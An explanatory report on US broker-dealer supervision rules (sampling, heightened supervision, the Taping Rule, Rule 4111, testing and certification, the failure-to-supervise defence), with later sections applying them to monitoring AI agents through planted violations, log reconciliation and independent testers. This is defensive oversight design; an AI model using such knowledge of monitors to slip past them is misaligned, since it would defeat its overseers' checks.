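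Donald McElligott, a vice president at Global Relay, estimates in the company's *State of AI in Surveillance Report 2025* (2025) that older systems produced 100 false alerts for every message worth reviewing. The burden looks lighter in a survey on the surveillance of mobile messages, reported in ThinkAdvisor's *4 issues hurting mobile comms compliance* (2025). In that survey, 78 per cent of compliance teams dealt with false alerts at least weekly but only 27 per cent did so daily, and the average team spent 308 hours a year dealing with them, or about six hours a week.

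Even a good lexicon can produce mostly false alerts when violations are rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 breaks a rule, and the lexicon flags every one of these but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. A million messages will then produce 100 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so 99 per cent of alerts are false. For half of the alerts to be real, the lexicon could wrongly flag only about one innocent message in 10,000. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that reads brokers' email or the logs of AI agents.

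### Language models as readers

Vendors offer two main ways to review messages with language models. McElligott explains that some systems use a small model to find phrases similar to known suspicious ones, then ask a larger model to explain each hit. Others have a large model read the whole conversation and judge it against written instructions. The second type of system should recognise that Dana's "can't lose" was about football. Context matters especially in instant messaging, where a short chat can produce hundreds of separate records and a word list may flag one of them in isolation.

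In Global Relay's *Almost one third of firms leveraging AI for communications surveillance* (2025), 31 per cent of respondents already used AI in surveillance or intended to within a year. The share reluctant to adopt it had fallen from 57 to 38 per cent since the company's 2024 survey. Adoption appears slower among FINRA's member firms, only a quarter of which report using generative AI for any purpose, according to Almazora. In 2025 FINRA found that the most common use was summarising documents and extracting information from them. FINRA's figures don't cover older machine-learning classifiers, however.

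A-Team Insight reports that one firm cut its alerts by 98 per cent, from about 900,000 to 16,000, by tuning a language model. This presumably saved a great deal of work, but it improved supervision only if the 16,000 still included the real violations. Some interviewees doubted the practical value of vendors' AI, and one said it was too early to judge. McElligott's claim that large language models "don't produce false positives" is hard to believe.

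In Global Relay's report, Elise Kindig, a compliance officer at the financial firm StoneX, proposes a better test, a full month's review comparing what the AI caught with what the lexicon caught. If the firm also read a random sample of the messages that neither flagged, it could estimate how much both missed.

Firms also worry about explaining a model's decisions to regulators. Respondents to Global Relay's survey rated explainability 9.14 out of 10 for importance. Ugne Willard, who runs communications surveillance at Barclays, argues that accuracy has to come first because AI adds so much to traditional detection methods. An anonymous respondent disagreed, saying a firm can't judge a trader's answer to an alert if it doesn't know why the alert appeared. A firm can test how often a model is right without understanding how it works, so this objection applies more to investigating alerts than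 to choosing software.

### Does AI make sampling unacceptable?

Hoyle thinks sampling is becoming harder to defend because AI tools can now review every message without a proportional increase in staff. On this account, regulators accepted samples only because nobody could read everything, and never decided that a sample was sufficient, so firms that still sample have lost their main justification. An examiner could compare such a firm with similar firms that review everything, and conclude that its system was not reasonably designed. Hoyle concedes that the rules do not require full review and that no regulator has announced a change.

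The history gives this argument some support. FINRA's explanation for the 1998 change is that email had made full review difficult, not that full review was unnecessary. What counts as reasonable can also change as tools improve. A large firm with no software for searching its email would probably struggle to defend its system today.

FINRA's recent actions suggest otherwise, however. In 2025 it criticised firms for inadequate samples, but not for sampling itself. In July 2026 it proposed letting firms approve fewer retail communications in advance. FINRA said in the same notice that generative AI tools could be part of a reasonable supervisory system if firms vetted, tested and monitored them, but it did not suggest that firms must use them to review everything.

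Hoyle also overstates the contrast between sampling and full review. A lexicon already scans every message the firm captures, and people read only a selection. AI would improve the scan, but people would still read only a selection. Hoyle's argument is therefore stronger against keeping a crude word list when a much better tool is available than against random sampling. Firms would still need random samples to check for messages the AI missed.

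Full review also creates more work. If a language model wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of 5.5 million messages, reviewers would face about 5,500 false alerts a day, as many as the large institution's existing system produced in total. Accurate alerts also take time. McElligott expects surveillance teams to go from one or two real risks a day to 20 or 30, each of which someone must investigate, and thinks regulators will have to adapt. This forecast is hard to reconcile with Hoyle's view that the same team could cope. A firm that fell behind would also have a written record of warnings it had not followed up.

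Cost is another obstacle, especially for small firms. In Global Relay's survey, budget ranked a close second to data security among the barriers to AI. FINRA judges a supervisory system partly by the firm's size and business, so it might be reasonable to expect Barclays to buy a tool but unreasonable to expect the same of a firm with ten brokers.

Concerns about data security are partly about customers' privacy, because a firm that uses a vendor's model may have to give the vendor access to every message. Global Relay cites an analysis that found 97 of the 100 largest US banks had a data breach through an outside company in 2024. FINRA suggests contracts that prohibit putting sensitive information into a vendor's open-source AI tool.

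Having an AI system read every message would also reduce staff privacy. A reviewer who reads a 5 per cent sample sees few of a broker's personal remarks, whereas an AI system would see them all, and firms may be tempted to look for more than rule-breaking. Global Relay, describing a 2026 industry survey, mentions inappropriate language and tone as early signs of misconduct. Privacy is a weaker objection for AI agents, which have no personal correspondence to protect, although their logs may be full of customers' data. False alerts could be a worse problem with agents, however, because they can produce far more for the software to read.

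## Closer review of high-risk brokers and firms

A firm that reads 5 per cent of most brokers' emails may read far more from a broker with a poor record. FINRA calls this closer review heightened supervision and usually lets the firm decide who needs it. Two rules apply to whole firms and leave them less choice. The Taping Rule requires a firm to record every customer call if too many of its brokers came from firms that regulators shut out of the industry. Rule 4111 lets FINRA restrict a firm's business and its access to some of its money if the firm and its brokers have a much worse record than similar firms.

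### Brokers with a history of misconduct

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-15* (2018) lists what firms should consider when deciding which brokers need heightened supervision. The list includes customer complaints, arbitration cases, disciplinary actions, criminal matters, internal investigations and dismissals for cause. A pattern of complaints can matter even if nobody has ruled on any of them.

None of these events automatically requires a heightened supervision plan, but the firm must reasonably decide whether its ordinary supervision is enough for a broker with such a history. If the firm never considers the question and the broker gets into trouble again, FINRA will weigh that failure when deciding whether to discipline the firm.

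Suppose four of Dana's customers complain in one year that she pushed them to trade too often. Her firm should design a supervision plan to address that problem. FINRA believes the plan should at least put a suitably trained principal in charge, give Dana extra training, have both of them acknowledge the plan in writing, and provide for periodic checks on whether it is working. FINRA has also seen effective plans that place the supervisor close to the broker, review more of the broker's messages, inspect the broker's office more often, and speed up the handling of complaints.

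Dana's firm might therefore review every trade she recommends to a retired customer but keep sampling her other work. Full review takes much less work when it covers one broker and one kind of activity.

The notice sets no fixed length for a plan, so the firm must judge when the risk has passed. The period is clearer in two situations FINRA singles out. The first involves brokers who need FINRA's permission to stay in the industry, including anyone convicted of a felony in the past ten years. Those already at a firm may keep working while FINRA reviews an application. The second involves brokers who appeal a FINRA disciplinary decision. They can also keep working, because the appeal generally suspends the penalty.

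In 2018 FINRA encouraged firms to consider heightened supervision during both periods and proposed making it compulsory. Rule 9285 now requires it while a disciplinary case is on appeal. FINRA (2025) has proposed amending that rule as part of a wider revision of its disciplinary procedures.

### The Taping Rule

The Taping Rule dates from 1998 and is now FINRA's *3170. Tape Recording of Registered Persons by Certain Firms*. A firm becomes a "taping firm" when enough of its registered staff have worked at "disciplined firms" in the past three years. Disciplined firms are mainly those that a self-regulatory body has expelled, or whose registration the SEC has revoked, over their sales practices.

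| Registered staff at the firm | Staff from disciplined firms that trigger the rule |
|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | 40% or more |
| 10 to 19 | 4 or more people |
| 20 or more | 20% or more |

The count leaves out people who spent no more than 90 days in total at disciplined firms and have no disciplinary history of their own. A firm with fewer than five registered staff can't become a taping firm, even if all of them came from the same expelled firm.

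A taping firm has 60 days to start recording all phone calls between its registered staff and existing or potential customers. This applies to everyone registered at the firm, including brokers with clean records. The firm must review the recordings, keep each one for at least three years and report to FINRA every quarter. It must keep these procedures in place for three years.

The rule requires the firm to record every call, but it does not set the share that a person must listen to. If ten brokers each spent three hours a day on the phone, the firm would have 30 hours of new recordings every day. It would probably use software or sampling to choose which calls to review, as other firms do with email.

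### A small firm crosses the line

Suppose a firm has nine registered staff, three of whom came from an expelled firm. That is 33 per cent, below the 40 per cent threshold. The firm then hires a fourth broker from the same expelled firm. With ten registered staff, it now faces a test based on number rather than percentage, and four such brokers are enough to trigger the rule, even if the new one has done nothing wrong. If the new broker had come from elsewhere, the rule would not have applied.

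A firm that comes under the rule for the first time may cut its staff within 30 days instead of recording calls. If this firm dismisses the new recruit, only three of its nine brokers will be linked to the expelled firm, and the rule will no longer apply. It must give FINRA the recruit's name and can't rehire that person for 180 days. If it dismissed a broker with no link to the expelled firm instead, four of the remaining nine, or 44 per cent, would be linked to it, and the rule would still apply.

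The firm cannot get out of the rule's requirements by hiring more brokers. Even if it could, it would need to hire 11 with no such link to bring the share below 20 per cent. The firm could instead ask for an exemption, but FINRA grants these only in exceptional circumstances, and a firm may not both seek an exemption and use the staff cut.

### Restricted firms

Rule 4111 took effect in January 2022. It looks at many more kinds of trouble than the Taping Rule, and FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-34* compares the process to a funnel. Each year FINRA counts six things at every firm:

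- decided cases against its brokers, including larger settlements
- pending cases against its brokers
- its brokers' dismissals from, and internal investigations at, earlier firms
- decided cases against the firm
- pending cases against the firm
- brokers who came from expelled firms

FINRA divides each count by the number of people registered at the firm during the past year, then compares the result with a threshold for firms of that size. A firm moves to the next stage if it has at least two recorded events and reaches at least two thresholds. One of those thresholds must concern decided cases or brokers from expelled firms, so pending accusations alone are not enough.

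FINRA's staff then consider whether the numbers are misleading, perhaps because the firm has already fixed the problem. If they still have concerns, a firm at this stage for the first time gets 30 business days to dismiss enough people to fall below the thresholds. If the firm doesn't do this, or has reached this stage before, FINRA calculates a deposit, and the firm can contest both the deposit and the "restricted" label. FINRA can also impose conditions, such as an outside compliance audit or limits on new accounts. The firm can't withdraw the deposit without FINRA's consent, even after leaving the industry.

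The process is easier to follow in FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Reid & Rudiger LLC* (2026), a hearing officer's decision about a firm with roughly 300 customers. Ten people had been registered there during the year in question. Two of them accounted for three decided cases, or 0.3 per registered person, above the threshold of 0.2. Four people had received formal warnings that FINRA's staff meant to recommend disciplinary action, which amounted to 0.4 pending cases per registered person, above the threshold of 0.1. The firm declined the chance to cut staff.

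Rule 4111 has no formula for the deposit, so FINRA's staff devised one. They set a range between 5 per cent of the firm's average quarterly pay bill, or $23,348, and 10 per cent of its average quarterly revenue, or $75,667. An analyst scored the firm's roster, supervision and recent examinations. The firm got eight points out of nine, nine being the worst, which put the deposit at $66,947. The staff then doubled this because customers had about $6.1 million in pending claims against the firm, which had only $333,674 in spare capital. They rounded the result down to $133,000.

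FINRA imposed the label and the deposit in February 2026, and the hearing officer upheld both in June. By then the firm had already stopped operating. FINRA separately found that the firm and its cofounders had traded excessively in 20 customer accounts, causing about $2.7 million in losses. The deposit would have covered about 5 per cent of those losses, although its main purpose is to change a firm's behaviour, not to compensate customers.

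### How many firms the rules have caught

Both rules appear to have applied to very few firms. FINRA publishes no list of taping or restricted firms, so outsiders have to search BrokerCheck, its public database of firms and brokers. *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* (Rozen, 2024) reported that a search of nearly 3,400 active firms and 12,500 inactive firms found two taping firms and no restricted firms. Reid & Rudiger has since received the restricted label, and other firms may have too. FINRA had 3,184 member firms in 2025, according to *Dual Registration Hits Majority Among FINRA Reps in 2026 Snapshot* (Nicholson, 2026).

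More firms enter the Rule 4111 process than are labelled at the end of it. Longo reports in *Finra's Risky Broker-Dealer Rule Has Significant Gaps, PIABA President Says* that 1.3 per cent of firms met the numerical criteria on 2019 data. Some of these would have dropped out when FINRA's staff looked more closely, and others could have avoided the label by dismissing brokers.

The Taping Rule may apply to few firms because so few firms now count as disciplined. In July 2026, FINRA listed only two from the previous three years, Cantone Research and Reid & Rudiger. Former Reid & Rudiger brokers may count towards the rule's threshold at whichever firm hires them next.

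### Dismissing brokers instead of supervising them

The low numbers could mean that the rules deter firms from employing many risky brokers, or that firms have learned to stay just below the thresholds. Rozen reports that in 2022, when Rule 4111 came into force, firms began to change their hiring and dismiss brokers with marks on their records. Gregg Breibart, a lawyer who represents firms, said most of his clients had "done everything in their power to avoid even getting close to the line".

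FINRA wanted firms to react in roughly this way. It designed Rule 4111 to push firms to improve before they were labeled restricted, and it let them cut staff to avoid the label. But a dismissed broker may move to another firm, since the ban on rehiring applies only to the firm that made the cut. Customers are better off if the new firm supervises the broker well, but they gain little if risky brokers scatter across several weak firms that each stay below their threshold. A count of restricted firms doesn't show which of these happened, so someone would have to follow the dismissed brokers and compare their later records.

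Firms can also game fixed thresholds, and FINRA's *Rule 4111 Frequently Asked Questions* rules out some of the obvious methods. A firm that has met the criteria can't undo that by hiring brokers with clean records to lower its average. Anyone registered at the firm during the past year counts, so dismissing a broker the week before the calculation doesn't remove that person's record from it. A firm that uses the staff cut must dismiss people completely, not just end their registration, and can't rehire them in any role for a year.

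The ban on diluting the average applies to the staff cut, so a firm that expected to be flagged could apparently still game the test by hiring brokers with clean records before the annual calculation. FINRA makes this easier by sending firms interim results during the year. It sends them because it wants the criteria to be transparent and objective, and a firm that knows the threshold has a chance to improve. A vaguer test would be harder to game, but it would also be harder for firms to challenge when FINRA made a mistake.

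Critics have also called the rule unfair to small firms. AdvisorLaw, a company that works for financial advisers, said FINRA's claim to treat all firms alike was a "smokescreen of fairness", according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's New 'Restricted Firm' Plan Is on Its Way* (2021). FINRA responds that it compares each firm only with others of a similar size. In the 2019 data, no large firm met the criteria, which partly supports the critics, but 2.5 per cent of mid-size firms did, nearly twice the rate for small ones.

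PIABA, a group of investors' lawyers, objected in its *Comment Letter* that FINRA planned to keep the restricted label private, which would leave investors unaware of the risk. FINRA later decided to make the label public from June 2023 (*Regulatory Notice 23-07*, 2023). FINRA (2022) accepted that publicity might put some restricted firms out of business, but expected the many steps before designation to limit the damage.

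### First offenders and slow records

A system based on past records can't single out a broker who has never been caught. FINRA replies that heightened supervision adds to ordinary supervision, so while Dana's record is clean, her firm should still check her emails against the lexicon and keep them in the pool for random sampling. Past misconduct helps predict future misconduct, but a firm that moved all its reviewers to brokers with bad records would miss everyone else's first offence.

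Records also build up slowly. FINRA began investigating Reid & Rudiger in 2020 and sent the formal warnings in 2024, but the firm did not meet the Rule 4111 criteria until 2025. FINRA counts pending cases partly to shorten this delay. The firm objected that pending cases are only allegations, and that FINRA could make any firm meet the criteria by sending enough warnings. The requirement for a second, more solid measure limits that danger, and Reid & Rudiger had three decided cases.

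### What could trigger closer review of an AI agent

The most obvious trigger for closer review of an AI agent is an incident, such as a payment to the wrong account. The deployer could respond as Dana's firm did, by examining every payment until it found the cause and continuing to sample the agent's other work. Because agents work so quickly, the deployer would need to act much faster than FINRA does.

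A new model version could also trigger closer review, even if the agent has done nothing wrong, because its record comes from the old version and may be a poor guide to how the new one behaves. The deployer could review all of the new version's work at first, then only a sample if the results were good.

Giving an agent new permissions can justify closer review even if its model hasn't changed. For example, an agent that drafts payments can cause embarrassment, but it can also lose money if it's allowed to send them. In its guidance on heightened supervision, FINRA similarly asks firms to consider a broker's current activities as well as past conduct.

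A deployer would also have to decide when closer review ends. In brokerage, the firm decides when an individual plan ends, review under the Taping Rule lasts three years, and Rule 4111 requires an annual recalculation. A fixed period suits agents badly because one agent may do more in a day than another does in a year. The number of actions reviewed without a serious fault would be a better guide.

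Deciding whose record to keep is harder. Suppose a company runs 200 copies of one agent, and a single flaw causes four of them to make one bad payment each. Separate records for each copy would show four agents with one mistake each and 196 with none, while a single record for the model would show four failures in a system that all 200 agents share. Reid & Rudiger raised a similar question when it argued that four warnings from one investigation should count as one event. The hearing officer counted four, because Rule 4111 counts entries on individual brokers' records. Counting separately makes sense when four people may each have broken the rules, but it makes much less sense for four copies of one program.

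Dividing incidents by the number of agents would be misleading too, since a company could halve its incident rate by doubling its number of copies and leaving the new ones idle. Incidents per action would be harder to manipulate. Dismissal would also be ineffective if a company replaced a faulty copy with another, because it would in effect be rehiring the same broker.

The Taping Rule may offer a better approach because it treats a shared background as a reason for closer review, even of people who have done nothing wrong. A deployer could log the model version, instructions, tools and permissions behind each action. If a faulty instruction caused the bad payments, every agent with that instruction would move to full review. If the model was the cause, every agent running on it would move to full review, including any that had never made a payment.

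## Testing and certifying the supervisory system itself

A firm with a sensible word list, a fair random sample and a strict plan for its riskiest broker can still miss a fraud because nobody connected one office's mailboxes to the archive. FINRA Rule 3120 therefore requires a firm to test its supervisory procedures and report the results to senior management, and Rule 3130 requires the chief executive to certify each year that the firm has processes for keeping those procedures sound.

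### The fraud behind the testing rule

Frank Gruttadauria, a branch manager, stole from his customers for 15 years. The SEC's June 2004 order approving NASD's testing rule (Federal Register, 2004) puts the total at more than $100 million from over 40 clients, while NASD's *SEC Approves New Rules and Rule Amendments Concerning Supervision and Supervisory Controls* (2004) puts it at about $40 million. Gruttadauria sent clients false account statements and had some of the real ones mailed to post office boxes he controlled. Someone outside the branch who phoned customers to confirm their addresses would have had a better chance of catching him than someone reading his email more closely, who might have found nothing.

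Several firms called the proposed rule an overreaction to one determined criminal. NASD replied that it was not reacting to any particular event, although it later described the changes in a notice as a response to the Gruttadauria case. It also refused to issue the requirements as best practices, because it thought only a rule would change firms' conduct. The rule took effect in January 2005 as NASD Rule 3012, and FINRA moved its testing requirement into Rule 3120 in 2014.

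### What firms must test and report

FINRA's *3120. Supervisory Control System* requires a firm to designate one or more principals to test and verify that its supervisory procedures are reasonably designed. The principals must amend the procedures or write new ones where the tests show a need. At least once a year, they must send senior management a report that describes the firm's controls, summarises the test results and significant exceptions, and sets out any new or amended procedures.

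A firm that had gross revenue of $200 million or more in the previous year must add a table of the customer complaints and internal investigations it reported to FINRA. It must also add a discussion of the year's compliance work on trading, investment banking, fraud prevention and sales practices, finance and operations, supervision, and money laundering. According to Notice 14-10, FINRA took these requirements from a New York Stock Exchange rule and expects the added information to help its own staff as well as the firm's managers.

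Firms need not test every procedure every year. FINRA's *Supervision Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* lets them choose what to test based on risk and use samples, taking into account their sources of revenue, past problems, customer complaints and new products. A firm can't leave an area out solely because it has had no problems there. It may also count an internal audit as its test, provided the audit adequately tests the procedures and the annual report discloses its use.

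Firms can do much of this testing by reviewing documents. NASD's *Guidance Regarding Rule 3012(a)(1) Requirement to Test and Verify a Member's Supervisory* (2005) advises firms to list their businesses and the rules that apply to each, identify what those rules require, compare the requirements with their written procedures, and fill any gaps. This review would reveal that a firm had started selling options without a procedure for reviewing options trades, but it might not reveal that the firm's surveillance software had stopped receiving the trades.

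### Finding out whether the system works

A firm can test the system in operation by planting violations and counting how many it catches. Suppose a tester sends 50 emails from a dummy broker's account to a dummy customer, each containing an improper promise about a share. The software flags 40 of them, and reviewers escalate 28 of those, so the system as a whole has caught 56 per cent. The firm needs a better lexicon or model to catch the ten emails that the software missed, and better training or a lighter workload for the reviewers who wrongly cleared the other 12.

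The tester has to send the fake emails through the ordinary mail system, because planting them directly in the alert queue would test only the reviewers. The reviewers should not know which emails are fake. Even then, the test covers only the kinds of violation the tester thought of, and a real broker's violations may be subtler.

Re-reviewing cleared alerts avoids that problem by using real messages. If reviewers closed 2,000 alerts last quarter, a second person could re-read 200 chosen at random without seeing the original decisions. Finding six that should have been escalated would suggest about 60 in the whole batch, though with so few finds the true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 130. This test cannot detect violations that never triggered an alert, and two reviewers with the same training may make the same mistake.

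Neither exercise would show that some messages never reached the archive. To detect that, the firm has to compare the number of messages the mail system sent with the number the archive captured and the number the software scanned. In the earlier example, 40 brokers send 2,400 emails a day. If the archive holds 2,340, the shortfall is 2.5 per cent, which a manager might ignore. But if the firm counts by broker, it may find that all 60 missing emails are Dana's. Even if the counts match, they don't include anything Dana sent from a personal phone.

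Trades, calls and chats may each reach the surveillance software through a separate data feed, and any of these can fail. A feed can also omit a field, such as the customer's age, so that a check for unsuitable sales to older customers never finds a match. A broken feed can look like good behaviour on a dashboard, since both produce no alerts. The firm can send a test record through each feed to confirm that the expected alert appears, and repeat the test whenever someone changes the software at either end.

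### What is compulsory

| Practice | Status |
|---|---|
| Testing whether procedures are reasonably designed, amending them and reporting yearly | Required by Rule 3120 |
| Testing an inspected office's procedures for protecting customers' money and confirming changes of address | Required by Rule 3110 |
| Re-reading messages that reviewers have cleared | Suggested in FINRA's 2007 guidance on email |
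| Checking that alerts work and receive the right data | Listed by FINRA as an effective practice against money laundering |
| Planting violations and reconciling message counts | Mentioned in neither Rule 3120 nor NASD's 2005 guidance on testing |

A firm that skips the voluntary tests still takes a risk, because the principal is responsible for flaws in the software's criteria whether or not anyone tested for them.

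FINRA's examiners have found weak testing. In its December 2025 oversight report, FINRA criticises firms for not re-evaluating their surveillance for market manipulation as their business, customers or markets changed. Some had set thresholds too high or too low to identify meaningful activity. Others had tested their defences against money laundering without properly assessing critical parts, such as how they detect and report suspicious activity. These findings fall under rules other than 3120, and FINRA does not say how many firms were at fault, but a good Rule 3120 test should catch such failures.

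### Who may do the testing

Rule 3120 does little to ensure that testers are independent. NASD said in 2004 that it expected testers to set aside any business considerations that conflicted with full compliance, but the rule does not stop the principal who wrote a procedure from testing it. NASD's 2005 guidance says that a sole proprietor can test his own procedures. A one-person firm could not meet a stricter rule without outside help, but a large firm could assign the testing to someone else on its staff.

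FINRA is stricter about money laundering. Its *3310. Anti-Money Laundering Compliance Program* requires an independent test every year, or every two years for certain firms that don't serve customers. The tester may be an employee or an outsider, but must know the relevant law. The rule excludes anyone who performs the work being tested, the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme, and anyone who reports to either. FINRA's 2025 findings include firms whose testers lacked the necessary independence and qualifications.

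### What the chief executive signs

FINRA's *3130. Annual Certification of Compliance and Supervisory Processes* requires the chief executive to certify that the firm has processes to establish, maintain and review its policies, modify them as circumstances change, and periodically test their effectiveness. The chief executive must meet the chief compliance officer at least once in the 12 months before signing to discuss these processes, the firm's compliance efforts, any significant problems and plans for new lines of business.

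The chief executive's signature does not attest that the firm obeyed the law or that its supervisors did their jobs. It also does not, by itself, make the chief executive responsible for supervising a particular line of business. But a chief executive who signs after the compliance officer has concluded that there is no adequate basis to do so breaks FINRA's rule on standards of honour in business. This gives the compliance officer something close to a veto, unless the same person holds both jobs, which Rule 3130 allows.

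A separate report must support the certificate. It describes the processes, how often the firm carries them out and who is responsible, but it need not contain any conclusions. It goes to the board and its audit committee, if the firm has them, while the report of test results required by Rule 3120 goes to senior management. A firm may combine the two reports, and FINRA recommends considering the test results when judging whether the processes are good enough. But a board could receive everything Rule 3130 requires without learning that the firm had missed 22 of 50 planted violations. The chief executive could still sign the certificate truthfully, because the firm has a process for testing.

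### Is the certificate just paperwork?

NASD's original proposal, in June 2003, was stronger and would have required both the chief executive and the chief compliance officer to certify that the firm had "adequate" policies and procedures. Even this would have covered the adequacy of the system but "not necessarily the implementation of that system in each instance", according to ThinkAdvisor's *NASD Proposes Annual Chief Compliance Officer Certifications* (2003).

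Most of the 166 comments were hostile. NASD conceded that full compliance at a given moment was hard to certify while rules and businesses kept changing, so it let firms certify that they had "processes" rather than adequate policies. It later dropped the requirement that the compliance officer sign the certification. The SEC approved this version in September 2004, in an order in the Federal Register (2004), and it took effect that December as NASD Rule 3013, the forerunner of Rule 3130.

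The industry still objected after the wording changed from "adequate" to "processes". In the Securities Industry Association's *Comment on Proposed Chief Compliance Officer and Chief Executive Officer Certification Requirement* (2004), three industry groups argued that attesting to processes offered "illusory protections" at best. They predicted that executives would demand certificates from their subordinates, who would demand them from theirs, and that compliance staff would spend their time on this "sterile exercise" instead of looking for violations. The groups did support the annual report, the documented meetings and the presentation to the board.

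The groups also warned that customers' lawyers would use the certificates against the executives who signed them. Because they represented those executives' firms, they had an interest in avoiding this. But a signature can create legal costs without improving supervision. Their objection to the wording is also strong, because a reader learns little about how well a firm supervises its staff from a certificate that remains true when the tests go badly.

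The main argument for certification is that it makes the chief executive pay attention. Investment Executive's *SEC approves NASD compliance rule* (2004) quotes Robert Glauber, then NASD's chairman and chief executive, as saying that a culture of compliance begins with "a clear commitment at the top from the CEO". The SEC expected certification to motivate firms to keep their compliance programmes current, and said it would add to existing duties rather than duplicate them.

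The rule gives some support to both sides' predictions. A chief executive who has read the report, met the compliance officer and signed the certification will find it hard to claim not to know how the firm supervises its staff. But most of that benefit comes from the meeting and the report, which the industry groups had accepted anyway, and the signature mainly adds a named person and a deadline.

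NASD seems to have seen the danger that certification could become paperwork. In a footnote in *IM-3013. Annual Compliance and Supervision Certification*, its official interpretation of the rule, NASD warned that holding the required meetings would not be enough, and emphasised testing. Rule 3130 omits the footnote, although the certificate still mentions testing the effectiveness of policies.

### Testing the oversight of AI agents

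A deployer could run the same tests on its oversight of AI agents. It could stage a forbidden action, such as a payment to an unapproved account, in a setting where no real money moves. It should record whether the monitoring software raised an alert and how long the overseer took to respond. An agent that takes 300 actions an hour will take another 100 during a 20-minute delay, and 200 agents with the same fault will take 20,000.

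Reconciliation works best against a record that the agents cannot write to. If the bank lists 1,012 payments and the agents' logs show 1,000, the logs are missing 12 payments that reviewing the logs alone would not have revealed. The deployer should also check the data feeds whenever someone gives the agents a new tool, since the tool may work without sending any data to the monitoring software.

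Yearly tests would be too infrequent for systems that change every few weeks. In its 2005 guidance, NASD told firms to ask whether new lines of business or new laws had made their procedures obsolete. The system supervising an AI agent should be retested whenever the agent gets a new model, tool or set of instructions, and the deployer could plant a few violations each week between tests.

The independence requirement in Rule 3310 is a better model than Rule 3120 for deciding who tests the supervisory system. It would exclude the engineers who run the monitoring, the head of oversight and anyone who reports to them. That leaves an internal audit team with enough technical skill, or an outside evaluator of the kind some AI laboratories already use. The vendor of the underlying model would be a poor choice because it has a commercial interest in a good result.

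Separating the testers from the team responsible for the monitoring may not be enough if both rely on the same model. A model asked to invent violations may produce only the kinds that monitoring built on the same model already recognises. People, or a model from another developer, should write at least some of the test cases.

A senior executive at the deployer could also sign a yearly certificate for the board, preferably one that avoids the main weakness of FINRA's Rule 3130. It would state the share of planted violations that the system caught, the number of actions missing from the logs and any faults awaiting repair. FINRA can punish a chief executive who improperly signs a Rule 3130 certificate, but a voluntary certificate would carry no such penalty unless a regulator or a contract imposed one.

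## The reasonable-supervision standard and defence

Section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, 2017) lets the SEC punish a firm that "has failed reasonably to supervise" someone who breaks securities law. The firm has a defence if it had a sensible system and followed it, even if a broker still cheated customers. The provision doesn't mention sampling, but a firm may rely on samples because the law requires it to supervise reasonably, not to prevent every violation.

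Congress added the provision in 1964. Until then the SEC could not proceed directly against a firm's supervisors. In a 1960 case against the brokerage firm Reynolds & Co., it therefore treated the supervisors' failure to supervise as "participation" in the brokers' misconduct. Longstreth (1982), then an SEC commissioner, said in his speech *The Duty to Supervise* that this theory might not have survived a contested case.

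Section 15(b)(6) now covers individuals. The SEC can censure supervisors, restrict their work, suspend them for up to 12 months or bar them from the industry. A firm can lose its registration. In either case the SEC must also find that the sanction is in the public interest.

### What the SEC must prove

The SEC has to show that somebody violated securities law, that this person was subject to the supervision of the firm or individual charged, and that the supervision was not reasonable. If Dana defrauds a customer, the principal assigned to her is plainly her supervisor, and the argument will be about what the principal did. The SEC can't use this provision if Dana breaks only a FINRA rule, because the provision's list of laws and regulations doesn't include FINRA's rules.

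The violator must also be a "person". Catalano's *Someone Should Have Done Something!* notes, in a history of this kind of liability, that the Exchange Act defines a person as a natural person, a company or a government body. An AI agent appears to be none of these. If an agent misled a customer, the SEC would probably have to charge the firm with misleading the customer, or find a human violator whom somebody had failed to supervise.

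### The defence

A person has not failed reasonably to supervise if two conditions hold. First, the firm must have procedures, and a way of applying them, that "would reasonably be expected to prevent and detect, insofar as practicable," the violation. Second, the person charged must have reasonably carried out their duties under those procedures, without reasonable cause to believe that people were ignoring them.

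Supervision can therefore fall short of the standard even when the manual is good, if the principal never reads it, or when the firm works diligently, if its word list could never have caught the violation.

The system also has to suit the particular violation. In a 1994 ruling, the SEC said that a branch manager could not escape liability on the ground that his work as a whole had earned a "hypothetical passing grade". A firm can't excuse a poor review of trades by showing that it reviews email well. Likewise, if a deployer's monitoring catches 99 per cent of its agents' errors but most of those errors are typing mistakes, the figure is little evidence that the monitoring would catch unauthorised payments.

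### When the system is broken but nobody has cheated

Catalano points out that section 15(b)(4)(E) only sets out when the SEC may impose a sanction and contains no duty to supervise. That duty comes mainly from industry rules such as FINRA's Rule 3110, which requires a system "reasonably designed to achieve compliance". Nothing in the rule's wording makes this requirement depend on a broker having broken another rule.

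If a firm's surveillance software stops receiving email for six months and nobody notices, but all its brokers follow the rules, the SEC has no failure-to-supervise case. FINRA can still discipline the firm for a deficient system. FINRA's approach is the better one to copy for AI agents, because the deployer would be at fault for a broken monitor before any agent had done harm.

No fixed checklist determines whether a supervisory system is "reasonably designed", and Longstreth said there was "no litmus test" for inadequate supervision. In practice, a tribunal asks whether a sensible firm in the same position, knowing what the firm knew at the time, would have expected the system to work.

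### A firm that won

The standard was lenient toward the firm in the SEC's *In the Matter of Dean Witter Reynolds Inc* (2001). Michael Oberholzer, a broker in Hayward, California, traded excessively in three elderly clients' accounts to generate commissions, a fraud called churning. One client, Leona Svogar, had left school after tenth grade and asked for income and safety. Her retirement account averaged about $269,000, but Oberholzer made $6.7 million of purchases and sales in it over four years. She had also lent him $90,000 without interest.

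Dean Witter's computers screened accounts every month for heavy trading. Compliance staff then questioned the branch manager, Henry Auwinger, who was supposed to examine the account, interview the broker and call the client if necessary. Software could count trades, but a person had to find out whether the client understood and controlled them. Compliance staff queried these accounts repeatedly, and each time Auwinger replied that nothing was wrong.

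The SEC's enforcement lawyers argued that someone senior should have checked the manager's answers when the same accounts kept appearing, and that the software should have flagged accounts with too much money in one stock. The firm's experts knew of no competitor that did either in the early 1990s. One of them said that flagging every concentrated account would produce too many flags for the surveillance to be effective.

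The judge sided with the firm and dismissed the criticisms as hindsight. The enforcement lawyers' expert had conceded that the system gave Auwinger the information he needed to stop the fraud. Auwinger had already settled with the SEC, so his conduct was no longer at issue. The SEC later made the judge's decision final with a short notice, so the decision carries less weight than an opinion from the commissioners would.

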